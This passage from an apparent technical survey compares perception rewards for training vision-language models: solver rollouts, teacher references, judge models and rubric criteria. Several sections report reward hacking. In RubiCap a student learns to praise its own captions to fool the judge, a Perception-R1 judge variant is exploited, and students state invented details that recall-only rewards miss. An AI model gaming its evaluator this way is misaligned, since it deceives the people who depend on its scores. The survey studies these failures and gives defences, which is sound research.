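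The useful part of an update grows in proportion to the correlation r, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of descriptions. The value of a batch is therefore roughly r² times the number of descriptions, so a reward with half the correlation needs four times as many descriptions. Five descriptions with four attempts each use 9.8 units, about the same as eight descriptions with one attempt each, which use 9.9. In the 1,000-description example, if all wrong descriptions pass equally often, four attempts per description is the better choice, with a batch value of 5 × 0.70² ≈ 2.4 compared with 8 × 0.44² ≈ 1.5 for one attempt.

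The next table extends the comparison to other values of N. It gives the value per unit of cost relative to a single attempt.

| Attempts (N) | Attempt costs 24% of a response | Attempt costs as much as a response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 1.45 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 0.49 |

The best number of attempts is about

N = √((1 − s) / (c × s))

Survey statisticians use this formula to decide how many people to interview in each village. With s = 0.19, it gives about four attempts when c is 0.24 and about two when c is 1. With a capable solver and open questions, s may be above 0.7, and the formula then gives little more than one attempt. If the answers are very short, as multiple-choice answers can be, c is small and the formula gives many attempts, which are useful until harmless errors limit the gain.

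This calculation considers only the perception reward, so it undervalues G. Each additional full response also adds an outcome reward to compare with the others in the group. A larger group is also more likely to contain a correct description, and adding secondary rollouts doesn't change that chance. If the model reads an image correctly only 5% of the time, a group of five includes at least one correct description in 23% of cases and a group of eight in 34%. Hard images therefore need a larger G, and the extra attempts help where the model already reads the image correctly some of the time.

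### A stronger solver

Replacing the solver with a more capable one can help more than either. In the earlier illustration with open questions, the weak solver had an r of 0.33 and the capable one 0.85. The weak solver would need about 22 attempts per description to match a single attempt by the capable one. Even if the capable solver were ten times as large and used about ten times as much compute per token, it would use less compute overall.

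If the capable solver also guesses the answer from a quarter of the insufficient descriptions, its r falls to 0.66. The weak solver could match that with about six attempts. So before adopting a larger solver, it's worth measuring on a labelled sample how often it succeeds with good and with poor descriptions.

### Extra attempts where the first ones disagree

The calculations so far use the same N for every description. But some descriptions pass or fail every time, and a fifth attempt on those adds little.

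Several recent papers address the similar problem, one level up, of how many full responses to sample for each prompt. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a statistical model to predict the success rate on each prompt, then divides a fixed total of responses among the prompts to minimize the variance of the gradient. After an initial allocation, it assigns the remaining responses one at a time to the prompt that benefits most. For RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, the variance for a prompt with n responses is proportional to 1/(n − 1), so the third response halves the variance, while the ninth reduces it by only an eighth. The method also sets a minimum number of responses per prompt, because a very small set seldom shows a difference, and a maximum to avoid overfitting.

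Other methods adjust the number of rollouts as results come in. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) uses the first few responses to estimate the chance that a group will end up with both right and wrong answers. With no prior assumption about the success rate, four failures in a row imply a 56% chance that the next four will fail too. The method uses two thresholds on its estimate to decide when to stop sampling. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) assigns responses across the whole batch one at a time, choosing the question for each based on all the rewards so far. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses results from earlier steps to give fewer responses to prompts that keep producing groups without a signal. It also lowers the total for a step when few of the prompts are informative.

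The greedy rule also applies to secondary rollouts. After n attempts on a description with success probability q, one more attempt reduces the variance of its average by q(1 − q) / (n(n + 1)). For the same n, this reduction is almost three times as large for a description that passes half the time as for one that passes 90% of the time.

How much this saves depends on when the checking starts. In the 1,000-description example, suppose the solver makes two attempts, and two more only if the first two disagree. That takes 2.8 attempts per description on average and gives an r of 0.64, the same r as three attempts for every description. The saving is small because two attempts often agree by luck, and about 30% of the descriptions that pass twice are wrong.

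Starting with four attempts works better. If the solver makes four more only when two or three of the first four succeed, it averages 5.6 attempts per description and r reaches 0.80. This uses 30% fewer attempts than always making eight, which raises r only to 0.81. These figures come from an idealized example in which all wrong descriptions pass equally often, and no published training run has tested the rule on image descriptions.

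Giving up early on a whole group is riskier for descriptions than for answers. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the outcome reward provides no learning signal. But a group of descriptions may contain a correct one even if every attempt to answer from them fails. Qwen3-VL-2B succeeds 31% of the time when given a correct edge list, so four attempts from a correct description would all fail 23% of the time.

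The reward should remain the share of attempts that succeed, so that failed attempts still count. Repeating only the failed attempts and giving full credit for any success would also give wrong descriptions more chances to pass. In the 1,000-description example, allowing up to four tries would pass nearly all the right descriptions but also 76% of the wrong ones, and r would fall from 0.44 to 0.27.

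## Comparing the description with a stronger model's account of the image

A secondary rollout can fail because the solver reasons badly, and extra attempts only average out these errors. Comparing the description with a reference avoids the problem because it needs no solver. A teacher model writes an account of each training image once, before training starts, and this account replaces the missing perception label. The reward then measures how well each description matches the account.

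### Copying the puzzle

The comparison is simplest when an image has only one correct transcript, as in the graph-colouring and Sudoku puzzles. For these puzzles, Wu and colleagues could use a program to compare Gemini 3 Flash's transcript with the one from the student (the model in training), so they needed no second model to judge the description.

On graph colouring, the teacher reward nearly matched true labels in perception accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B solved 21.0% of the puzzles with the teacher reward, 18.8% with the outcome reward alone and 22.4% with true labels, though each figure comes from a single run.

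When the reward requires an exact match, one misread cell lowers it as much as fifty. If Gemini copies about two thirds of the Sudoku grids perfectly, as its correlation suggests, and its mistakes fall on cells at random, it reads about 99.5% of the cells correctly. Its mistakes would affect a reward based on the share of matching cells much less, though Wu and colleagues did not test such a reward.

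For photographs and most diagrams, which have no standard transcript, a developer can break the teacher's account into separate facts and count how many appear in the student's description.

### From worked solutions to a list of facts

Xiao and colleagues did this in Perception-R1, using Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the teacher, writes a worked solution to each of the 2,101 training problems.
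2. The researchers keep the 1,442 problems for which it reaches the known answer.
3. Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only language model, extracts facts that the solution takes from the diagram and that the problem text does not mention, such as "GE = 10". Its instructions tell it to leave out the results of reasoning.
4. During training, another copy of Qwen2.5-32B receives the facts and the student's response. It marks each fact 1 if the response states it and 0 if not.

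With m facts and marks o₁ to o_m, the perception reward is

r_v = (o₁ + … + o_m) / m

One example in the judging model's instructions concerns a parallelogram JKLM with sides JK = 3f − 6 and ML = 2f + 8. The sample response uses both lengths but calls the figure a parallelogram without identifying it as JKLM. It gets 0 for the parallelogram and 1 for each length, so the reward is 2/3.

The full reward is

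R = 0.1 r_format + 0.9 r_answer + 0.7 r_v + r_repetition

where the last term is a penalty for repeated phrases. If neither response is repetitive and both follow the layout, a correct answer always beats a wrong one. It scores at least 1.0 even if it states none of the facts, while a wrong answer that states all of them scores 0.8. The perception reward therefore separates responses whose answers are equally right or equally wrong.

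Because the teacher is solving a problem, its solution includes the lengths and angles that matter and leaves out details such as line colours. The student does not have to write a separate description, and the judging model searches the student's whole response. PeBR-R1's keyword reward, from Chen and colleagues, is a simpler version that uses single words instead of facts.

Xiao and colleagues checked the facts for 100 problems by hand and found minor misreadings in four. They report this as 96% accuracy, counting problems without an error rather than individual correct facts.

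An accurate fact may still be a poor test of perception. In a sample of 99 facts from Geometry3K, 82% could only have come from the diagram, about 10% required some reasoning, and 8% repeated the problem text. In a sample from the geometry dataset GeoQA+, only 25% came from the diagram and 39% repeated the text. If the reward were based on those facts, a student could earn more than a third of it by restating the question. The researchers chose Geometry3K for this reason, and a developer should run the same check before using another dataset.

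Preparing the references took about 1.1 million generated tokens, compared with 134 million for the worked solutions used by Vision-R1. Training went through the problems 25 times without calling Gemini again. The judging model used more resources than preparing the references. It made each training step 44.5% longer than with GRPO alone and occupied eight of the 16 GPUs, although those eight were idle about 69% of the time.

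### What the perception reward added

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two visual mathematics benchmarks, MathVerse and WeMath, and on MMMU-Pro, which covers many university subjects. The last column is the average over these three benchmarks and five others.

| Training | MathVerse | WeMath | MMMU-Pro | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 61.4 | 37.0 | 47.4 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 51.3 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 50.6 |
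| Perception-R1 without the perception reward | 53.0 | 70.4 | 40.1 | 51.7 |
| Perception-R1 without the repetition penalty | 52.6 | 68.5 | 40.6 | 51.6 |
| Full Perception-R1 | 54.3 | 72.0 | 42.4 | 53.0 |
| Supervised training on Gemini's solutions | 39.1 | 49.1 | 35.2 | 44.1 |

Full Perception-R1 scores 3.0 points higher than answer-only training on MathVerse and 2.4 points higher on average. Without the perception reward, it still scores 1.7 points higher on MathVerse, apparently because of the repetition penalty. The perception reward adds the other 1.3 points on MathVerse and 1.4 points on average. The reward and the penalty work best together, since rewarding a model for mentioning facts encourages repetition. Xiao and colleagues added the penalty after they saw this repetition.

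The method also beat answer-only training by an average of 2.1 points in two other settings. One used Qwen2-VL-7B as the student. The other used 16,800 examples from the Mulberry dataset, most of them about charts and simple drawings. The teacher in that experiment was an open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, so the method does not depend on Gemini. Both experiments compared the full method with plain GRPO, so they do not separate the effect of the perception reward from that of the repetition penalty.

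It is unclear whether references work better than self-rewarding on ordinary images. The Vision-SR1 paper, *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), left Perception-R1 out of its retrained baselines because Perception-R1's annotations were not public. The two methods also use very different training data, so their published scores cannot be compared fairly.

### Training the student to copy the teacher

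A developer who already has the teacher's solutions could train the student to reproduce them. When Xiao and colleagues tried this with the same 1,442 solutions, the student scored lower on seven of the eight benchmarks than it had before training. Its average fell from 47.4 to 44.1, and its MathVerse score fell from 47.4 to 39.1. The exception was EMMA, which tests reasoning across images and text, where the student scored 28.3, higher than Perception-R1's 27.5.

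One likely reason is that supervised training makes the student copy every token, including the phrasing and long arguments of a much stronger model. With so few examples, the student may learn that model's style without its ability. In Perception-R1, the student writes its own solutions, and Gemini only influences which ones are reinforced.

The result does not rule out supervised training in general. Lu and colleagues trained their VCap model from Qwen3-VL-8B, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on VCap's captions. For each image, they used the caption that the VCap reward scored highest out of eight. The fine-tuned copy averaged 82.0 on CapMAS, slightly above VCap's 81.5. Imitation probably works better when the examples resemble what the student model could already have written.

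A larger dataset may also help. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B is first trained to imitate about two million Gemini captions, then trained with reinforcement learning on 10,000 images. A run that skipped the imitation stage ended with more hallucinations. When only one or two thousand worked solutions are available, the evidence favours using them as references.

### When the teacher misreads the image

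If the teacher reads GE = 10 as GE = 16, the reference penalizes every student response that gets the length right. This is worse than a random grading error. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a wrong reading passes and ρ⁻ the probability that a right one fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, explain that random errors multiply the average difference in reward between right and wrong responses by

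J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If 20% of verdicts flip at random, J is 0.6, so the signal is weaker but still favors correct readings. If the teacher misreads a fact, it marks every correct reading of that fact wrong, so ρ⁻ = 1 and J = −ρ⁺. The reward for that fact then provides no training signal if no response shares the mistake, and reinforces the mistake if any does.

If five responses differ only in how they read GE, and four correctly read it as 10 while one repeats the teacher's 16, the wrong response gets an advantage of +2.0 and each correct one gets −0.5. Sampling more responses or running the judging model again does not help, because every comparison uses the same wrong fact. In Perception-R1, the error would recur on each of the 25 passes through the data.

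Xiao and colleagues tested robustness by flipping some of the judging model's marks at random. The average score fell from 53.0 to 51.9 with 10% flipped and 51.5 with 20%. The version without any perception reward scored 51.7, so flipping 10% removed most of the reward's benefit and flipping 20% removed all of it. They call the method robust because both scores still exceed the 50.6 of answer-only training. These are single runs, and random flips provide little evidence about how the method handles mistakes the judging model makes repeatedly.

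*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types of error on arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, accuracy stopped improving at a lower level. By about step 50, nearly all the wrong answers were close enough to pass. A judging model that accepts "about 10" for GE = 10 could have the same effect on perception.

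The damage from a teacher's mistake also depends on whether the mistake follows a pattern. If Gemini misreads one blurred label, the student cannot earn rewards on other images by repeating that mistake. Gupta and Joshi found that errors tied to particular inputs either erode accuracy gradually or do limited harm. But if the teacher assumes that every angle that looks square is a right angle, a student that assumes the same will earn rewards whenever such an angle appears.

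A developer can ask the teacher to read each image several times and keep only the facts that the readings agree on. This catches occasional mistakes but not those the teacher makes every time. A second teacher from another company may catch some of those, though fewer than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

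### Images lost to the filter

Keeping only problems that the teacher answers correctly makes the references more reliable, because a misreading often leads to a wrong answer. Suppose the teacher misreads 20% of diagrams and solves 90% of the problems it reads correctly but only 30% of those it misreads. The filter then keeps 78% of the problems, and the share it misread drops from 20% to about 8%.

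The filter also discards 70% of the misread diagrams in this example. These are probably among the hardest to read, so the student gets no perception reward on many of the images where it most needs to improve. The filter also removes some easily readable diagrams because the problems that go with them were too hard for the teacher. Xiao and colleagues lost 659 problems, or 31%, at this stage.

A developer can keep the discarded problems and train on them with the outcome reward alone. Alternatively, they can ask the teacher for several solutions and use one that reaches the right answer, but this gives a teacher that has misread the diagram more chances to guess correctly.

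The filter is much less effective when the teacher is weak. When Xiao and colleagues examined 50 problems solved by the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found an essential misreading in 11 of its 30 correct answers. If that model supplied the references, more than a third of those that passed the filter would contain such a misreading.

### Inventing facts costs nothing

Perception-R1's reward measures recall but not precision. The judging model is instructed to focus on whether information is present, "not on its correctness or relevance". So a response that states all three reference facts and adds two nonexistent right angles still gets the full perception reward.

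As with the solver's test, the student can therefore gain by stating uncertain details as facts. The outcome reward discourages guesses that lead to a wrong answer, but not false statements that the solution doesn't use.

In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this problem in image captioning. Their completeness reward comes from asking a solver questions about the image, as in CapRL, and does not penalize invented details. When they trained on it alone, the reward kept rising late in training while the captions became less accurate. They then added a correctness reward, for which a small vision-language model checks up to five claims from each caption against the image.

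The table shows their results on images from OCRBench, which tests text reading:

| Reward | Questions answered from the caption (%) | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

On chart images, training for completeness alone slightly improved both scores, so the harm depends on the task.

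Rewarding only precision can be worse. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) describes a model whose reward measured how many of the objects it mentioned were absent from the image. The model learned to name fewer objects, and recall fell from 71.3 to 20.6. A reward that combined precision and recall kept recall at 70.2, with a precision of 93.2. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise combines the two in a weighted average and penalizes excessive length.

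Lu and colleagues give VCap's reward model the image as well as the reference, because the reference may omit true statements. The reward model looks for facts that the student left out and statements that contradict the reference, then checks each one against the image. The student loses no reward where the image shows that the reference is wrong.

Comparing the student's description with a stronger model's reference catches an invented detail only when the reference covers the same point. Suppose an image has 40 describable facts, the reference covers 10 of them at random, and the student gets three of the facts wrong. The probability that the comparison misses all three mistakes is (30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38), or about 41%. If the reference covers 20 facts, the probability falls to about 12%.

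The improvement in the accuracy of VCap's captions appears to come from the correctness score. Training with the full reward raised the factuality score on CapMAS from 76.3 to 81.5. Without the correctness score, factuality was 76.0, no better than before training, while coverage fell by only 0.6 points.

*ClaimDiff-RL* also checks each difference between the student's caption and the reference against the image, and weights mistakes by severity. If it finds six differences and the student has made one mistake of maximum severity and one of half that, the reward is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. A caption with no differences gets a neutral reward, so the student cannot earn a perfect one by saying very little. The method also penalizes too many hedges, such as "possibly" or "A or B".

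Both systems need a model that can see the image every time they score a description, so they lose much of the efficiency gained by reading each image only once. However, they reduce errors caused by the reference and penalize some invented details.

### How much better the teacher has to be

A teacher's description is a useful reference only if it is correct where the student sometimes goes wrong. A teacher that is only slightly more accurate overall can help a lot if its mistakes fall on different images from the student's, but one that fails on the same difficult images helps little, even if its overall accuracy is higher.

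The teacher's advantage also shrinks during training. Qwen3-VL-2B solved 50.6% of Sudoku puzzles after training on the outcome reward alone. A misread digit usually ruins the solution, so the model must have read roughly half the grids or more correctly. Gemini 3 Flash seems to read about two thirds correctly. A developer may then need a stronger teacher or hand-checked references to make further progress.

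VCap is a partial exception, because its first references came from Qwen3-VL-8B, the same model it then trained. Removing the image from the reward model lowered the CapMAS average only from 81.5 to 81.0, so the image check seems to explain little of why such weak references were enough. Removing the reference instead lowered the average to 77.7, slightly below the untrained model's 77.9.

A possible explanation is that a model's correct statements recur across its captions more often than its mistakes do. If so, a statement is more likely to be true when another caption by the same model agrees with it. This agreement would not correct errors that the model makes consistently, and a different teacher is most useful for those. Before paying for references, a developer can therefore check how many images the teacher reads correctly in a sample of labelled images that the student misreads.

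## Asking a stronger model to judge the description

Comparing a description with a reference only checks the points the reference covers, so it misses many invented details. A developer can avoid this by giving the teacher the image, the question and the student's description, and using the teacher's verdict as the reward. This method needs no reference, so it works for street scenes and posters as well as geometry diagrams. However, the teacher has to read the image again for every response, and its misreadings directly affect the reward.

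### A yes-or-no question

When Wu and colleagues moved from puzzles to the real images in Vision-SR1's training data, they used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open vision-language model, to judge the descriptions. It answers "yes" if the description is accurate and sufficient for the question, and "no" if the description includes something invented or if a necessary detail is missing or wrong. The reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

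In the earlier example of a shop's sales chart, a description that gives April's sales as 510 instead of 480 should fail, because the judge can check the number against the bar. A description that says only that sales rose should also fail. A correct list of monthly values should pass even if the student then reasons badly, because no solver has to work from the list.

A "no" doesn't show whether the description invented something or left something out. If every description in a group has a fault, they should all get 0, and the group provides no perception signal. The prompt also doesn't tell the judge to reject a description that states the answer, so the student may still earn the reward by stating it.

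Wu and colleagues had labels for the puzzles but did not report a correlation for the yes-or-no judge, so it is unclear how closely its verdicts track perception. The teacher reward's correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 on the puzzles came from a different procedure, in which Gemini 3 Flash transcribed each image without seeing the student's version. A judge that sees the student's claim first may accept it too readily. Training with this judge brought small gains on two of three real-image benchmarks, so its verdicts probably carry some information.

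### Checking every sentence

*More Than the Final Answer* (Just, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to give a more detailed verdict. The judge quotes each sentence of the description, explains its assessment and gives a score. It then decides whether the description is enough to solve the problem without the image. The reward is 1 only if every sentence is correct and unambiguous and the whole description is sufficient.

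The PeRL-VL system trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 80,000 questions. The table shows its score on HallusionBench, which tests whether models report things that are not in the image, and its average on four other benchmarks covering mathematics, university subjects, general questions and text reading.

| Training | HallusionBench | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 67.3 |
| Answer-only | 37.7 | 71.0 |
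| With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judge | 40.2 | 71.4 |
| With GPT-4o as judge | 47.2 | 72.2 |

Answer-only training made hallucination worse, while training with GPT-4o's verdicts reduced it to below its original level. The gain on the other benchmarks was only 1.2 points. The pattern was stronger in a 3B student. Its HallusionBench score fell from 48.0 to 28.3 with answer-only training but was 51.8 with the judge. Its average on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points higher with the judge than with answer-only training.

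The answer-only model did not have to write a description, so some of the difference could come from the layout. Comparing the two judges avoids this problem because both students wrote descriptions and used the same reward formula. Replacing the 7B judge with GPT-4o added 7.0 points on HallusionBench and 0.7 on the others, which suggests the judge's ability matters. Just and colleagues write that the 7B judge beat answer-only training on every benchmark, but their table shows it slightly behind on MMMU, the test of university subjects (51.1 against 51.4).

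The method of combining the verdict with the answer reward mattered less. Three versions averaged between 66.6 and 67.2 over all five benchmarks, compared with 64.3 for answer-only training. The full system, which first trains the student on text-only reasoning, averaged 68.8. Most of the further gain came from HallusionBench, where it scored 55.9.

Just and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the reasoning in training responses. Among responses with correct answers, it found faulty reasoning in 41.4% after answer-only training and 33.2% with the strictest version of the judge reward. But GPT-4o had supplied that reward, so the student may partly have learned to write in ways that GPT-4o accepts.

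One of the paper's successful examples shows that a model can answer correctly after writing a poor description. The question asks for a missing amount in a table of four companies' accounts. The trained model's description names the rows and columns but gives none of the figures. Nobody could solve the problem from it, so it should earn 0 under the judge's instructions. The model then uses the correct figures in its reasoning and gets the right answer.

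Requiring every sentence to pass also makes the reward depend on length. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct sentences and catches 60% of wrong ones, with independent errors. A correct and sufficient description then passes 90% of the time if it has two sentences, but only 60% of the time if it has ten. If one sentence is wrong, the pass rates are 38% and 25%. The reward therefore separates correct descriptions from flawed ones less clearly when they are longer, and it favors shorter descriptions. The sufficiency requirement encourages the student to write more, but only about details that the question needs.

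### When the score rises without better answers

Xiao and colleagues also tested a version of Perception-R1 that replaced the fixed references with a judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The judge received the image and the student's whole response, and scored how well the two agreed from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Judge | Fixed references |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| MathVerse | 54.1 | 54.3 |
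| MathVision | 26.8 | 28.6 |
| WeMath | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| MMMU | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 40.6 | 42.4 |
| MMStar | 61.7 | 64.5 |
| EMMA | 26.6 | 27.5 |

The judge did worse than the references on all eight benchmarks, although the difference on MathVerse is negligible. It averaged 51.0, compared with 53.0 for the references and 51.7 for the version with no perception reward. Using the judge may therefore have been worse than using no perception reward, but that difference is too small to be sure of from single runs.

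Xiao and colleagues attribute the result to reward hacking. The judge's score rose quickly and levelled off after about 100 training steps. From then on, this student earned a lower answer reward than the one trained with references. They show these curves but no sample responses, so it is unclear what the student did to raise the judge's score.

The scoring rule may have contributed, because it measured agreement with the image, and a vague response can agree with the image without mentioning the length or angle that matters. Once nearly every response scores well, the judge's scores also barely distinguish them. When their answers don't distinguish them either, GRPO magnifies the tiny differences that remain.

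Fixed references do not prevent reward hacking if the model that applies them is weak. When Xiao and colleagues used a 7B text-only model to compare responses with the references, the perception reward again rose quickly and levelled off early. After training, the student's score had fallen from 47.4 to 46.1 on MathVerse and from 25.1 to 24.2 on MathVision. The experiments therefore support using references with a capable checker rather than a single general score, but they don't show that every judge with access to the image will fail.

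### Quoting the wrong claim

A judge can also identify which words in a response are wrong, and training can then penalize only those words. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Perceval to find these errors. A process reward model scores the steps of a response as well as its outcome, and Perceval scores only claims about the image. It checks the claims one by one, then outputs either a verdict that the response is correct or a list of the wrong passages, quoted word for word.

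The researchers took Perceval's training questions mainly from visual search tasks, which involve finding small objects in large images. Qwen2.5-VL models answered the questions, and a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the errors. The researchers then fine-tuned 3B and 7B versions of Perceval on the marked answers, so that training a student requires only Perceval as the judge and not the stronger model.

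A program finds the quoted passages in the response and adjusts the advantage of each token:

A′ = A − α m |A|

Here A is the usual GRPO advantage, m is 1 for a token in a quoted passage and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the penalty. The researchers chose α = 0.1. In a group with two correct answers out of five, the penalty lowers the advantage of a false claim from +1.22 to about +1.10 in a correct response and from −0.82 to about −0.90 in a wrong one.

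Perceval still reinforces a false claim that leads to a right answer, only 10% less than the rest of the response. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the advantage A is zero and the penalty disappears. Perceval therefore refines the outcome reward but, unlike a separate perception reward, can't replace it when it gives no signal.

The gains were modest. On V\*, the test of small details in high-resolution photographs, a 3B student scored 83.3 with Perceval and 80.1 with plain GRPO. A 7B student scored 86.4 and 84.3. V\* has only 191 questions, so the gains are six and four more correct answers. On RealWorldQA, the 3B student gained 2.8 points and the 7B student gained 1.0. On ChartQA, a test of chart reading, the 7B student scored 0.7 points lower with Perceval. The 3B student gained there, but the paper gives its score as 86.5 in one table and 85.0 in another.

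Raising α to 0.3 lowered the 3B student's V\* score to 78.5, below plain GRPO. Min and colleagues suggest that a larger penalty punishes correct words in the quoted passages too heavily. In "the mug is on the brick", for example, the position may be the only mistake, but the penalty also applies to "the mug".

Min and colleagues also tracked the share of responses in which Perceval found an error. The share fell and then levelled off. They take this as evidence against reward hacking, since a student learning to exploit the judge's mistakes would have kept lowering it. But the share could also level off if the student had learned to make some errors that Perceval misses while still making others that it catches. Knowing how accurately Perceval finds errors would help to separate these explanations, but they do not report it.

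### Writing the criteria in advance

Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, combine the judge with preparation before training. Their task is to describe an image in detail, without a question. For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Five vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, each write a caption. The student writes one too.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the image and all six captions. It treats a detail as correct if at least three of the five models describe it accurately.
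3. It looks for such details that the student missed or got wrong, and writes a pass-or-fail criterion for each. The criterion has a weight of 3 for a serious fault, 2 for an important one and 1 for a minor one.
4. During training, Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, checks each new caption against each criterion.

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the caption passes:

R = Σ wₘ yₘ / Σ wₘ

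where wₘ is the weight of criterion m and yₘ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If an image has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, and the caption passes the first and last, the reward is 4/6, or 0.67. In one example, the image shows a cake and the criterion requires the caption to report its inscription, "24 CARROT CAKE".

The researchers compared this reward with scores from 0 to 10 given by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which saw the image. They trained students on about 50,000 images. GPT-4.1 then compared each student's captions with those of the same model before training. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model:

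| Reward | 7B student (%) | 3B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a human caption | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 66.2 | 64.0 |
| Score from 0 to 10, with a human caption as reference | 67.2 | 7.8 |
| Criteria for each image | 70.8 | 68.6 |

The 7.8% result is a clear case of reward hacking. On most test images, the student ended up praising its own work instead of describing the picture, with sentences such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." The judge rewarded this even though it had both the image and a human caption. A 2B student collapsed in the same way. A reference is therefore not enough if the judge can still respond with a general impression of quality.

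Specific criteria make the judge's task easier. Replacing the 7B text-only judge with a 72B model that received the image changed the win rate only from 68.6% to 68.4%. Using four general criteria, such as clarity and the absence of self-praise, gave a win rate of 55.6%, compared with 67.6% for the specific ones. That test also changed the judge and the scoring scale, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

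The win rate also rose with the number of captioning models, from 58.2% when the criteria were based on one model's caption to 65.2% with three models and 67.6% with five. Weighting the criteria by severity gave 66.4%, against 64.0% with equal weights. The gain from weighting is uncertain because the standard setup's win rate ranged from 66.4% to 69.0% across the paper's comparisons.

RubiCap's 7B text-only checker worked, which is surprising because one of the same size failed in Perception-R1. Perception-R1's checker had to search a long solution for a list of facts, whereas RubiCap's judges one criterion at a time, using a written rule for passing it. This may explain the difference, but no experiment has tested it.

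Gemini writes the criteria before training, so they target the faults of the untrained student. New mistakes may appear later that no criterion covers, and a text-only judge cannot check the image for them. Huang and colleagues leave updating the criteria during training to future work. Human evaluators still preferred the 7B student's captions in 70% of comparisons with four other sources, and in 61% of comparisons with a 72B model.

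### How accurate the judges are

On HalDec-Bench, the broadest recent test of how well models detect caption errors (discussed earlier), Qwen3-VL-30B was well behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at telling right sentences from wrong ones. Qwen3-VL-30B is from the same family as the yes-or-no judge and is the same size. The test doesn't measure how well a model notices omissions, which a judge of sufficiency also has to do.

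Even Gemini 3 Pro did little better than guessing when judging its own captions. A model often misses the same details when judging a description as it did when writing it, so self-judging may miss the errors that training should correct. The weak HallusionBench result for PeRL-VL's 7B judge fits this explanation. A judge from another model family may catch more of these errors.

Judges can also react to things other than the content:

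- **Confident wording:** The self-praising captions earned high scores by asserting their own quality. Deleting such sentences before judging blocks the most obvious version.
- **Style and length:** A tidy layout or a long list can look thorough. In the RubiCap study, people found a 32B model's captions, full of headings and nested bullet points, hard to read, and noted that they contained more hallucinations than those of the 72B model. The instructions for the GPT-4.1 comparisons told the judge to ignore style and length, but an instruction does not guarantee that it will.
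- **Names and order:** A judge may favour a well-known model or the caption it reads first. Huang and colleagues hid the models' names and randomized the order in pairwise comparisons. Order does not matter when the judge sees one description at a time.

As with a teacher's repeated misreadings, running the judge again does not remove such a preference, and the student can learn to exploit it.

### Judge or reference

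The table compares the methods by the work they require during training and what a person can check afterwards.

| Method | Calls per response | Image needed during scoring | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge | 1 | Yes | One word |
| Sentence-by-sentence judge | 1, with a long output | Yes | A reason and score for each sentence |
| Perceval | 1, to a small model | Yes | The passages it rejected |
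| RubiCap criteria | 1 for each criterion | No | The criteria and the result for each |
| Fixed references | 1, or none if a program compares them | No | The facts and the result for each |

Judging can require many model calls. PeRL-VL generated 16 responses per question for 100 steps. If its batch size of 512 counts questions, GPT-4o had to judge about 820,000 descriptions, and each judgment was probably longer than the description. RubiCap's preparation for 50,000 images cost about $628 in paid model access, or 1.3 cents per image, and a small local model then did all the scoring.

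Preparing references or criteria in advance also makes errors easier to fix. If a person finds a wrong fact in one, correcting it once corrects every later reward for that image. A judge can repeat a misreading each time it is given the image, and a one-word verdict doesn't show the cause. Written reasons help, though they may not reflect what determined the verdict.

References are the better choice for diagrams, tables and other images whose relevant facts fit in a short list. A judge is more useful for open-ended images, where no list can anticipate every false statement. A developer can combine the two by checking every response against prepared facts or criteria and sending a sample of responses to a judge that looks for invented details.

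Before training, a developer can test the judge on edited descriptions, as with CLIP. The verdict should change if the developer removes a necessary fact or adds a false one, but not if they add headings or a sentence praising the description. If praise raises the score more than a missing fact lowers it, the student is likely to learn to add praise during training.

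## Training without known answers or a teacher

Most of the rewards described so far need either the correct answer to each question or a stronger model. CLIP similarity needs neither, but it barely changes when one detail in a caption is wrong. A developer who has only images, and perhaps some captions, can instead reward the model for producing consistent outputs, or plant an error in a caption and test whether the model detects it.

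### Letting the responses vote

*Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the known answer with a majority vote. Its method, MM-UPT, samples a group of responses to each question and treats the most common final answer as the label. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and GRPO then runs as usual.

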